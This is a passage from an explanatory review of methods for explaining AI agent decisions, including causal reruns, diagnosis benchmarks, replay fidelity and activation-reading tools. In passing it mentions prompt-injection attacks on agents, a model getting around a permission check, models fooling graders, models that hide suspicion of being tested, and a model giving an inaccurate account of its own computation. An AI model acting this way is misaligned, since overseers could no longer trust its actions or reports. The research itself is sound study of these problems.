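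Pakhomov and Nijkamp illustrate the risk with ActBench, a collection of attacks on agents that arrive either in an online service's response or in a local file. Service responses carried the attack in 84.9% of the runs in which the agent did something unsafe, but they also carried it in 84.6% of the tasks that could be classified. The first figure is therefore not evidence that agents are too trusting of online services. After adjustment for the kind of attack and the kind of unsafe behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, where 1 would mean no difference between the two sources. Its 95% interval ran from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data do not show that the source mattered.

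Several research teams define the decisive step as the one whose correction would have changed the outcome, but they have a language model guess from the log which step that was. The alternative is to correct a step and run the agent again.

### Causal Agent Replay

Shah's Causal Agent Replay is open-source software for rerunning an agent's decision with one thing changed. It treats a run as a causal model in which the agent's history, policy, actions and observations all affect what happens next. At the end of the run, a scoring function gives the outcome a number $y$ between 0 and 1.

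An intervention changes one of these things, and the agent then makes every later decision afresh. Because the agent's choices are partly random, the software repeats each intervention many times. The result is a distribution of outcomes, $P(y \mid do(\cdot))$, where $do$ marks a deliberate change as opposed to something that merely happened. There are five kinds of intervention:

| Intervention | What the engineer changes | Example from the refund |
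|---|---|---|
| Resample | Nothing, but the agent chooses again | See whether it decides to pay a second time |
| Action | Forces a particular action | Refer the case to a human |
| Observation | Replaces a tool's result | Return a photo of an intact lamp |
| Context | Edits the history | Delete the sentence about the manager |
| Policy | Switches to another model from this step on | Let a newer model handle the rest |

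In the invented refund example, the engineer's reruns with and without the sentence about the manager were context interventions. Resampling instead shows where in the run the outcome became settled. It works much like resampling written reasoning, except that the run also includes tool calls and their results.

Resampling has a complication. When the agent chooses again at one step, it also chooses again at every later step, so an early step can seem important only because a later one gets a second chance. Suppose the agent looks up the order, writes down a decision, calls the refund tool and then tells the customer. Suppose also that it decides to pay in 30% of fresh attempts and always carries out what it has written down. In the actual run, it paid. Resampling would give these results:

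| Step resampled | Runs that end in a refund | Fall from the actual run |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order | 30% | 70 points |
| Writes down its decision | 30% | 70 points |
| Calls the refund tool | 100% | 0 points |
| Tells the customer | 100% | 0 points |

The lookup made no difference, but it has the same score as the decision because resampling it makes the agent decide again. The size of the effect therefore can't identify the step responsible. Shah's rule is to choose the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Here that step is the written decision, the last point at which deciding again can still correct the outcome. The tool call that moved the money wasn't responsible, since by then the agent was only carrying out its decision.

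One of the rule's weaknesses is that whether an interval excludes zero depends partly on the number of reruns. If the agent abandons a refund at the tool call once in 200 runs, enough reruns will eventually show a significant effect there, and an engineer following the rule will then switch to blaming the tool call.

Resampling also works badly on mistakes that the agent makes almost every time. If the agent decided to pay in 99.9% of fresh attempts, resampling would almost never correct the mistake, and no step would stand out. The engineer would then have to force a different action or edit the history. She would need to do that anyway to learn why the agent decided to pay, because even when resampling locates a decision, it doesn't show which consideration produced it.

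### Two mistakes that cause one failure

Some failures happen only when an agent makes two mistakes. Suppose an agent misreads the refund policy and later skips the order record, and it sends the wrong refund only if it makes both mistakes. If the agent repeats either step, it makes that mistake again with probability 0.3. Shah uses a synthetic case with this structure.

Let $v(S)$ be the probability of failure when the steps in the set $S$ keep their actual, mistaken actions and the agent repeats the others:

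$$v(\varnothing) = 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09, \qquad v(\{1\}) = v(\{2\}) = 0.3, \qquad v(\{1,2\}) = 1$$

Repeating both steps lowers the probability of failure from 1 to 0.09, a total effect of 0.91. Repeating only the first step, with the second mistake left in place, lowers it from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. Repeating only the second step has the same effect, so the two effects add up to 1.4, which is more than the total. If the engineer instead measures the effect of repeating each step after the agent has repeated the other, each effect is 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21, and their sum, 0.42, is less than the total.

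The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it, averages over these possibilities. Start with both steps open to repetition, then fix them at their actual mistakes one at a time, and record how much each raises the probability of failure. Do this for every possible order and take the average. For $n$ steps, with $B_\pi(i)$ for the steps that come before step $i$ in the order $\pi$, the formula is

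$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v\big(B_\pi(i)\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(B_\pi(i)\big)\right]$$

With two steps there are only two orders:

| Order in which the mistakes are fixed | Contribution of step 1 | Contribution of step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1, then step 2 | 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 | 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 |
| Step 2, then step 1 | 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 | 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 |
| Average | 0.455 | 0.455 |

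The averages add up to 0.91, as they should. For an engineer who wants to know whether redoing one particular step would have helped, 0.7 is still the right answer. She overcounts only if she adds it to the figure for the other step. The Shapley value is useful for dividing responsibility, but 0.455 is not the probability of a different outcome.

Ten steps can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so Shah's software estimates the values from a random sample of orders. In the two-mistake case, it gave the mistakes values of 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step a value close to zero. It also found the pivotal step in a synthetic three-step run.

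Shah validated the method only on synthetic cases like these, where the right answer is known in advance. They are a good check on the calculation, but they don't show how well the method works on a language-model agent with a long history, where nobody knows the right answer and each estimate may need hundreds of expensive runs.

### Scoring a diagnosis by its results

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses reruns to test how well language models diagnose other agents' failures. The agents work in OpsWorld, a simulated back office of an online shop. In one kind of task, a customer wants compensation for late deliveries. The agent has to find the current policy among outdated ones, deduct earlier refunds and ignore a false claim in the customer's message. A program then checks the final state of the shop's records, where refunds must be correct to the cent.

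The diagnosing model reads the whole failed run and is told that it failed, but not why. It picks one step and a replacement for the agent's action there. The software restores the shop to its state before that step by repeating every earlier action and checking that each observation matches the original exactly. It then carries out the replacement action and lets the original agent continue without help, five times in all. The diagnosing model can't pass advice to the agent, because the software discards or shortens any free text in the replacement action.

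The agent might have succeeded on a second attempt whatever the diagnosis. Canale and Soulis therefore include a placebo, in which the software restores the same step, repeats the agent's original action and lets the agent continue another five times. If the agent succeeds in $n_{\text{new}}$ of the five runs after the replacement and in $n_{\text{placebo}}$ of the five after its original action, the diagnosis scores, in percentage points,

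$$100 \times \frac{n_{\text{new}} - n_{\text{placebo}}}{5}$$

They call this causal repair. To see what the placebo removes, they also chose steps at random and repeated the agent's original actions. The agent still succeeded in 27.7% of the continuations, although nobody had corrected anything. The random choices scored −0.6 points with the placebo, but without it, a model guessing at random would have received credit for more than a quarter of its diagnoses.

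Canale and Soulis tested how well 13 models could repair 62 agent failures. They kept only failures that recurred when the agent retried the task from scratch, and that it rarely avoided when restarted near its first irreversible action. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored highest, with 51.3 points and a 95% interval from 40 to 63. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, with 32.3, but the Claude models ran below their maximum reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Haiku scored 47.4. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, so the ranking means little. There were five failures that no model repaired.

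Always choosing the last step worked badly here. When the researchers made GPT-6.1 Sol change the last step of every run, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1.

In one failed run of 44 steps, the agent paid a series of late-delivery refunds and then sent an e-mail that did not meet the requirements. The 13 models disagreed about what to change:

| Change | Models | Successes after the change | Successes with the original action |
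|---|---|---|---|
| Send a different e-mail at step 43 | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Send a different e-mail at step 43 | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Look up one order at step 34 | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Look up another order at step 34 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Refund a different amount at step 42 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The last diagnosis did harm, since the agent often recovered from that point without help. This may be because restarting at step 42 lets the agent write a new e-mail, while the placebo at step 43 repeats the faulty one. But with only five runs per cell, the difference between 3 and 1 could easily be due to chance.

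A model's average score over 62 failures also doesn't show how unstable its individual diagnoses are. When Canale and Soulis ran GPT-6 Luna a second time on the same failures, its overall score hardly changed (33.5 points, compared with 37.1). But it chose the same step only 74% of the time, and its score on an individual failure differed by 21 points on average. Someone who wants to explain one decision should therefore not rely on one diagnosis, even from a model with a good average.

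### Repairs and causes

A successful repair is limited evidence about what caused a failure, because different repairs can fix the same run. In Canale and Soulis's example, an agent fails to read the policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy would fix the run, and so would correcting the refund. They count both repairs as correct because an operator mainly wants to know what works, but they accept that a study of why agents fail would need more than this.

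To find out whether the agent refunded the lamp because of the photo or the claim about the manager, an engineer has to change the supposed cause and let the agent choose what to do. If she instead replaced the tool call with a referral to a human, she would prevent the refund whatever had caused it, so she could not use the result to identify the cause.

Canale and Soulis also tested whether models that diagnose failures well can prevent them. Five models watched runs in progress, without knowing how they would end, and could each replace one action just before an irreversible step. On the same 62 failures, GPT-6.1 Sol's repair rate was 14.5 points lower in this role than after the fact. It tended to intervene early and make the agent read another document, after which the agent could still repeat its mistake. The other three models that did both jobs showed no significant difference between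 them.

The results come from one simulated shop, and one small model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced 41 of the 62 failures. It is still unknown how well a model would diagnose a stronger agent. The researchers tried to collect failures from an agent that succeeded on 92% of its tasks, but found none that recurred reliably enough to use.

### Does a rerun restore the same situation?

All of these methods assume that the engineer can return the agent to the same situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on 24 situations in a simulated environment where tools fail at random. They saved a snapshot of each situation and restored it five times. They replaced the agent with a fixed script, so any difference between runs had to come from the environment.

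The five restored copies had the same hash (a short digital fingerprint of the data) as the snapshot, and they behaved the same as one another in all 24 situations. But they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 situations when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

The copies differed from the original because the snapshot did not save how far the run had got through its sequence of random numbers. The sequence looks random, but a computer generates it from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Each copy had the same seed as the original but started the sequence from the beginning, so different tool calls failed. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position in the sequence too, the copies matched the original in all 24 situations. Rebuilding a situation by repeating the whole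 run from its start with the same seed also worked.

An engineer who compared the copies only with one another would have missed the fault, because they agreed perfectly. She would also have missed it if she had checked only the final result, which was the same every time because the script kept retrying failed calls. A language model might react differently to a failed call, but the experiment did not measure this.

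The engineer can fairly compare refund rates with and without the sentence about the manager by starting both sets of reruns from the same restored copy. But if that copy differs from the original run, the comparison explains what the agent does in a slightly different situation rather than its original decision to pay the refund.

### A proposed reporting standard

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to something in its history should support the claim with a rerun, or with a less demanding method that other researchers have validated against such reruns. In a rerun, the researcher restores the agent's situation, including hidden parts such as the random sequence, changes only what the explanation refers to, and lets the same agent continue.

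The researcher should also publish a replay certificate, which reports how often restored runs agreed with an unedited reference run. If her claim is about one exact sequence of events, the restored run must match the original step by step. If it is about behaviour rates, the rates need only agree within a margin she sets beforehand.

They describe four kinds of change to the history, which can all apply to the refund. The engineer can correct an error, such as a note in which the agent wrongly says that the order contains an approval. She can attribute the sentence about the manager to a tool instead of the customer, without changing its words. She can replace the sentence with irrelevant text of the same length. Or she can insert it into a conversation that did not contain it.

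The apparent source of a statement can strongly affect how a model responds to it. In an experiment on mathematics and logic problems, reported in *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) and cited by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct a wrong claim when it appeared to come from someone else than when it appeared in their own reasoning.

Editing the history can also create a situation that could never occur. If the agent has paid a refund by mistake, and the engineer deletes the refund from its history but not from the database, the agent will find a refund it has no record of making. She can avoid this by restoring the agent to a point before the mistake, or by changing the database to match the edited history.

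Researchers rarely meet this standard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures from their own notes. One model found one paper that restored a working situation partway through a run and continued the same agent, and the other found three. The counts are rough, and the papers were a convenience sample. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also reviewed individual methods that rerun agents, including Causal Agent Replay, and found that none reported a measured certificate. They do not apply the standard in their own two measurements either.

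### Which differences matter?

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) show how much the answer depends on what a researcher compares. They took 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps, and reran the recorded code without a language model. They accepted a replay only if the printed output, database changes and benchmark result all matched the original in two separate attempts.

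| What had to match | Accepted with the recorded settings | Accepted with the random generator reset before each interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, databases and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Databases and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Most of the gap in the first row came from login tokens, strings of characters that an app issues to prove that a user has logged in. The tokens varied from run to run, usually without affecting the databases, but Liu and Lu point out that a live agent reads them and could react to them.

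A replay can also pass the strictest check and still differ from the original in a way that affects what happens later. Liu and Lu had two reconstructions of one run that both passed. On each, they ran the same short program, which logged out of an account and then tried to change a playlist using a token from before the logout. The change succeeded in one reconstruction and failed in the other, where the logout had cancelled the token. None of the databases they had compared contained the list of cancelled tokens.

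They chose this case because it was instructive, so it can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. All 71 runs also come from one old version of AppWorld. But the case shows why a general certificate of accuracy is not enough. A researcher has to check the parts of the situation that the decision under study depends on.

### Models on someone else's servers

The language model is another source of variation. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable next word, so the same input should give the same text. On a provider's servers it often doesn't, and Shah gives two connected reasons.

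Computers round the results of their calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Servers process requests from several customers in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in the results can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the text then follows from a different word. Some of the newest models do not accept a temperature setting.

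Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent three requests to a hosted model with identical text and the same seed. None of the four pairs of responses they could compare matched. This test was very small and used a temperature of 1, and they could not rule out that the service had ignored the seed. On servers they controlled, all 34 calls came back identical. Shah also reports exact replay from a model on a local machine handling one request at a time with a fixed seed.

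With a hosted model, an engineer usually can't recreate the run itself. But if the company still offers the same version of the model, she can restore the agent's input many times and compare behaviour rates.

### Actions that nobody can repeat

If the agent paid a real refund, rerunning that step with live tools would pay it again. Even a lookup may give a different answer, because the order record now shows the refund. Shah excludes tools with real side effects and uses simulated tools in his demonstrations.

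Recorded tool results can replace live ones only while the agent keeps making the same calls. In the hosted-model test, 52 of 56 new calls had already departed from the original path. After the first departure, the log contains no result to return, so a simulation has to supply one.

People are harder to replace in a rerun than databases. Nobody can return the customer to the moment before she mentioned the manager and find out what she would have written if the agent had asked for proof. A language model can play her part, but any conclusion is then about how the agent would have behaved with that simulated customer.

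Rerunning the refund decision avoids most of these problems. The engineer needs only the input the agent had just before it called the tool, and she can stop each rerun once the agent chooses its next action, before any money is paid out. Questions about earlier turns are harder to test. For example, whether the agent would still have paid if it had first asked for the manager's name depends on how the customer would have answered. That answer has to be simulated, and the rerun can be no more reliable than the simulation.

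## Do readings of a model's internal activity explain the decision?

An engineer who has the agent's weights can look inside the model as well as rerun it. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a new list of numbers for the token, often thousands of them, called activations. If the sentence about the manager led to the refund, its influence must have passed through these activations before the agent made the tool call.

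A model's activations are numbers that people can't interpret directly. Examining single neurons helps little, because one neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. Researchers have therefore built tools that translate activations into a form people can read.

### Three tools for reading activations

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation $h$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

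$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

The entries $d_i$ are called features, and the strengths $f_i$ are zero for nearly all of them. A person or a language model labels each feature by looking at texts in which it is strong. To examine a single decision, the engineer picks some tokens and gets a list of the features active at each one, with their labels. At the word "manager", the list might include "claims of authority" and "complaints to a shop".

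An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. The engineer could select the customer's message and ask the oracle whether the agent took the claim to be true. Developers can only train an oracle on questions whose answers they already know, so the accuracy of its answer depends on how well that training carries over to this question.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers. A natural-language autoencoder consists of two language models. The first turns an activation $h$ into a written description $z$, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, giving $\hat{h}(z)$. Training reduces the average error of the rebuilt version:

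$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert h - \hat{h}(z)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

A description that omits something important makes the activation harder to rebuild. The trained versions recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. But the formula doesn't require a description to be true, and some contain false claims. For example, given a text about a historical dynasty, the tool may name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is more reliable than the details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring tokens.

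The tool has produced useful leads. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the tool's descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. This led the researchers to look for a fault in the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with responses still in the original language.

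### Attribution graphs

The tools above describe what is present at one point in the model. An attribution graph also traces how features at one point affect features at another, and finally the output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They first built a replacement model, which imitates part of the original using 30 million features that people can often interpret. For each prompt, they added "error nodes" to correct the differences between the imitation and the original, though nobody can interpret what these nodes contain. They then traced the connections back from the output, dropped the weak ones, and grouped related features by hand.

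For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", one path in the graph leads from Dallas to Texas, which combines with "capital" to lead to Austin. Another path leads directly from Dallas to Austin. The model apparently worked out the intermediate step, Texas, without writing it down.

In another case, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to add 36 and 59. The graph shows two parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the sum, while the other determines that it must end in 5, because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, in which you add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is correct, and a reader would have no reason to doubt the explanation, but the graph shows a different computation. Anthropic's summary of the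 research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, describes a mathematics problem in which Claude first settled on the answer the calculation should reach, then worked out steps that led to it.

Attribution graphs have limits that would matter in the refund case. Lindsey and colleagues found them satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes. Language models also use a mechanism called attention to move information from one token to another, and a graph takes the attention pattern as given without explaining it. A graph could therefore show what the agent did with information from the sentence about the manager, but not why the agent drew on that sentence more than on the photo.

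### Reading activations and changing them

Suppose a feature for "claimed approval" is strong just before the agent calls the refund tool. The feature might be just as strong if the agent were about to refuse, because the agent would have read the same customer message. The reading shows that the information was available to the agent, but not that it caused the refund. Whether it did depends on what the agent would have done without the information, and the reading comes only from the run that happened.

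To get the missing comparison, the engineer could suppress the feature, let the model continue, and compare refund rates over many runs, much as she did when she deleted the sentence from the prompt. Deleting the sentence tested whether it mattered at all, and suppressing the feature would test whether the sentence's influence passed through that part of the model.

Lindsey and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing the model's features. In the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test by editing a written description of the activations of Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a rhyme that would normally end in "rabbit". They took the description from the end of the first line, changed the rabbit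 and its carrots to a mouse and cheese, converted both versions back into numbers, and pushed the model's activations in the direction of the difference. With a strong enough push, the method worked about half the time, and the line then usually ended in "mouse" or "house".

Such experiments can also mislead. Researchers choose how strongly to alter the model's internal activity, and a large change may put the model into a state it would never reach in normal use. Some of the agreement between a graph and an experiment is also guaranteed, because the experimenters hold the earlier layers fixed at values the graph predicts. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to the effect on the model's output.

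### How CHIVE produces cases with known answers

To test whether readings help explain real behaviour, researchers need cases where they already know what made a difference. CHIVE, the system that found Gemma's mistake about the randomNum function, produces these cases by sampling a model's responses, screening them for unexpected behaviour, and testing 5 to 15 edits to the prompt.

The screening model rates each behaviour from 1 to 5 for how unexpected it is, and keeps behaviours that score at least 3 and occur in at least 30% of responses. It also writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour, and another model answers this same question for every response in every experiment. A judge then scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation. To test the tools, Karvonen and colleagues kept investigations that averaged at least 8 out of 10 over five judgements.

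An investigation of this kind costs about $1.90. The randomNum case shows how much it can establish for that:

| Change to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% (26 of 30) |
| Both parameters renamed, to a and b | 3% (1 of 30) |
| Only max renamed, to a | 17% |
| Only min renamed, to offset | 7% |
| Renamed to upper and lower | 57% |
| Surrounding code removed | 93% |
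| Comment added to explain what the parameters do | 73% |
| Model asked to look for bugs | 43% |

The surrounding code evidently did not cause the mistake, and a comment explaining the function barely helped. Changing either name alone was enough to stop the error from occurring at a high rate, so the explanation has to include both names.

The last row shows why Karvonen and colleagues don't trust the investigator's written conclusions. The investigator listed as refuted the idea that Gemma had noticed the bug and kept quiet to seem helpful, even though asking Gemma to point out bugs cut the error rate by 44 points. That effect falls between the researchers' thresholds of 15 points for a false claim and 50 for a true one, so the test would exclude the claim.

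### The tools against the transcript

Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript of a model's behaviour and a claim that a certain edit to the prompt would shift the rate of that behaviour by at least 30 points. The predictor estimated the probability that the claim was true. In one condition it had only the transcript. In the others it could also make up to five calls to a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder. It could not change the prompt or the activations, since that would mean running the experiment it was supposed to predict.

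On 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, none of the tools helped. The researchers repeated the test with two other predictors and got the same result. The scores are AUROCs, so guessing would give 0.5:

| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
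| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

Gemini did considerably worse with two of the tools than without them. For Opus, the differences were too small to matter, even when the researchers allowed more calls or more tokens per call. They also had another Claude model try overnight to improve the prompts and settings, without success. The tools gave no benefit on a second model, Qwen3-8B, with or without written reasoning.

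The researchers probably didn't use the tools carelessly. All four helped develop activation oracles, and three helped develop natural-language autoencoders, so they had good reason to want a better result.

### Why the readings did not help

The readings did affect the predictor's answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus changed its answer on 16% of true claims and 10% of false ones, mostly to "this edit will have no effect". Its accuracy therefore rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. Overall, it fell by about two points.

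The predictor failed on one case involving a tool call. A user asked Gemma what kinds of goals people set on Twitch, a streaming site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc". That name appeared only once in the prompt, as the default setting of a different tool, and replacing it stopped Gemma from choosing that channel. But xQc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers. The predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that the default was irrelevant. When given only the transcript, it had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

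The readings usually included both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a link between the two. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions contained an explicit statement of the causal relationship for only 3 of the 479 claims (0.6%) where the edit did change the behaviour, and such statements appeared in only 0.02% of individual descriptions. Weaker clues were more common, appearing for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but nearly all the useful information in them was already in the transcript.

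In the refund case, a reading might show that the agent's activations represented a claimed approval, a cracked lamp and a plan to pay. The engineer knew all of that from the log. She needed to know whether the claimed approval or the cracked lamp had led to the plan to pay.

### What the tools may still be good for

Earlier tests had gone much better. All three tools have helped investigators in auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk and see whether an investigator can find it. For instance, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with a natural-language autoencoder were better at discovering why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did.

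Karvonen and colleagues think this is because a planted quirk stands out. If developers train a model to keep a secret word, that word may show up in the activations even though it appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of an ordinary decision is usually some part of the prompt, and everything the tools detect is also visible there. On this account, the tools would be more useful if someone had tampered with the refund agent's training than if the agent had believed a customer.

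The behaviours in the CHIVE test were also fairly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories. The tools might find more in a model that writes code to fool its grader, because it might represent what it is doing more distinctly. But as the researchers point out in their post on the results, failing on simple behaviours is not a promising sign for complicated ones. A better reason for caution is that only about 9% of the prompts came from conversations with tools or standing instructions, and none was longer than 8,000 characters. An agent's history can be far longer, which might make the relevant detail harder for a predictor to spot and leave more room for a tool to help. The test also did not include attribution graphs.

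Another reply is that the tools can reveal beliefs that never appear in a transcript. A model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so. Natural-language autoencoders detect this suspicion more often in test conversations than in real ones, and less often after researchers make the tests more realistic. This is reasonable evidence that they are detecting something real, but it doesn't show that the suspicion affected what the model did. The readings also often come from activity after the action, when the model might be representing what it did rather than what it intended to do.

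Some researchers value the tools mainly as a source of hypotheses. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues took four behaviours that natural-language autoencoders had helped to explain, including the Russian replies, and described each to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause. In at least six out of ten attempts, the models' first three guesses included the cause the tool had suggested. The descriptions may have hinted at the causes, since whoever wrote them knew the causes, but the result makes it doubtful that the tool was needed to come up with these explanations.

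This affects how people should read system cards, the reports that AI companies publish about new models. Anthropic's system cards use these tools to support statements such as that a model considered it legitimate to get around a permission check. This reassures readers only if they take it to mean that the model would not have gotten around the check if it had considered that illegitimate, which is a causal claim. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on readings should count only as suggestive evidence, and should ideally be tested by changing the prompt or the activations. They also note that most such case studies in system cards do not report what someone could have concluded from the transcript alone. Without that comparison, readers cannot tell how much the tool added.

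### Are the units of explanation stable?

Changing a model's activations tests a proposed cause only if the part changed is labelled correctly. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that a claim about a model's internals is falsifiable only if it refers to a stable causal unit, predicts what an intervention will do, and comes with clear criteria for failure. They think many current claims do not meet these conditions. Changing one feature often affects several behaviours at once, the same change can work on one input and fail on a similar one, and different features can all appear to control the same behaviour. In one case, a feature for refusing requests, found in chat data, did not carry over to ordinary web text.

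They illustrate the problem with an imaginary translation model whose training data contains only male doctors. One of its neurons makes it choose the masculine form in Spanish. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would be correct grammar, and no example from the training data can show which. Similarly, a feature labelled "manager's approval" might respond to any confident statement. An engineer who suppressed it and saw refunds fall would have found a cause, but could easily mislabel it. To tell the two apart, she would need customers who were confident about something else and customers who mentioned an approval hesitantly.

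### Several explanations for one behaviour

More than one explanation of the same behaviour may pass every causal test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, meaning a subset of neurons and connections that might compute the function by itself. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit could be read as a sequence of logical steps in about 536 ways, which makes more than 45,000 explanations in total.

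They also tried the opposite approach, starting with two different algorithms for XOR and searching for places in the network that might implement each one. They tested each match by changing an intermediate value in the algorithm, making the corresponding change to the network's activations, and checking that the outputs agreed. Both algorithms passed without error, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways. So interventions are necessary to test an internal cause, but they may not rule out all but one explanation.

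When the researchers widened the network's hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to do several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models do many tasks, so the number of explanations could be less of a problem for them than these figures suggest.

Evidence from language models is mixed. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) studied how GPT-2 small, an early and very small language model, completes sentences such as "After Ann and Tom had lunch, Tom passed the bill to". The study varied seven choices an analyst has to make, such as how to disable a component and how to score the result, using only options from published software. Each resulting circuit was then converted into a standard statement about where in the model the behaviour arises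 and how many components it involves. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73% of the time. About 48% of the analyses placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers and 44% in the late layers.

The 73% partly reflects differences in circuit size. Among circuits of the same size, analyses disagreed about the location 27% of the time, compared with 38% for circuits drawn at random. The method therefore finds some real structure, but two competent analysts could still easily contradict each other. Under his rules, Mahale also discarded more than half of the analyses because they produced no usable circuit, and he tested only one model on one task.

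Different circuits may matter less if they do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits with different parts were interchangeable in Pythia, a family of small research models, in versions with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Mahale checked his own circuits for this and found that they did not behave alike. The two findings are compatible because *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied the inputs, while Mahale varied the analyst's methods.

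Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control the model can use any explanation that lets them do so reliably. In the refund case, the engineer found that removing the sentence about the manager lowers the refund rate, and this would hold whichever circuit carried the sentence's influence. Uniqueness matters when someone needs to know which circuit it was, for example to show that the agent never treated the customer's claim as an approval.

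An internal explanation may be least certain for close decisions, where the agent could easily have done something else. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. When a model was unsure of its answer, more than one group of neurons could often account for it. This was less common when the model was confident. In one experiment, two standard ways of disabling neurons also gave completely different results for the same neurons.

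## Can an agent say afterwards why it acted?

Most people start by asking the agent why it acted, because this doesn't require the model's weights or the specialised tools needed to read activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) traces the idea back to MYCIN, a rule-based medical program of the 1970s with a component for explaining its decisions. A program like that can list the rules it applied, but a language model has no such list. When someone asks why it paid a refund, it generates an answer the same way it generates any other text.

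A self-explanation given afterwards also differs from a chain of thought, which the agent wrote before the refund and which could have helped cause it. The later explanation can't have caused the refund and is at best an accurate report of why it happened.

### What the agent has to go on

Suppose a supervisor asks the support agent a day later why it refunded the lamp. The software gives the model the transcript with the supervisor's question added at the end. The model has no other memory of deciding, and any other model could read the same text. The transcript contains the customer's messages, the tool results and the model's own replies, but the software may have deleted the model's reasoning from earlier turns.

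In *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues doubt that such accounts involve real introspection. They cite Sarkar's argument that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its original output, with no extra information about how that process went. They add that models tend to agree with the people they talk to, which could make an account more pleasing without making it more accurate.

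But the agent may still have an advantage over an outsider. In most language models, text added at the end doesn't affect the activations for the text before it. So if the same model rereads an unaltered transcript, it computes almost the same activations as when it acted, while a different model computes different ones. Those activations are available when the model explains its action, but its answer may not use them.

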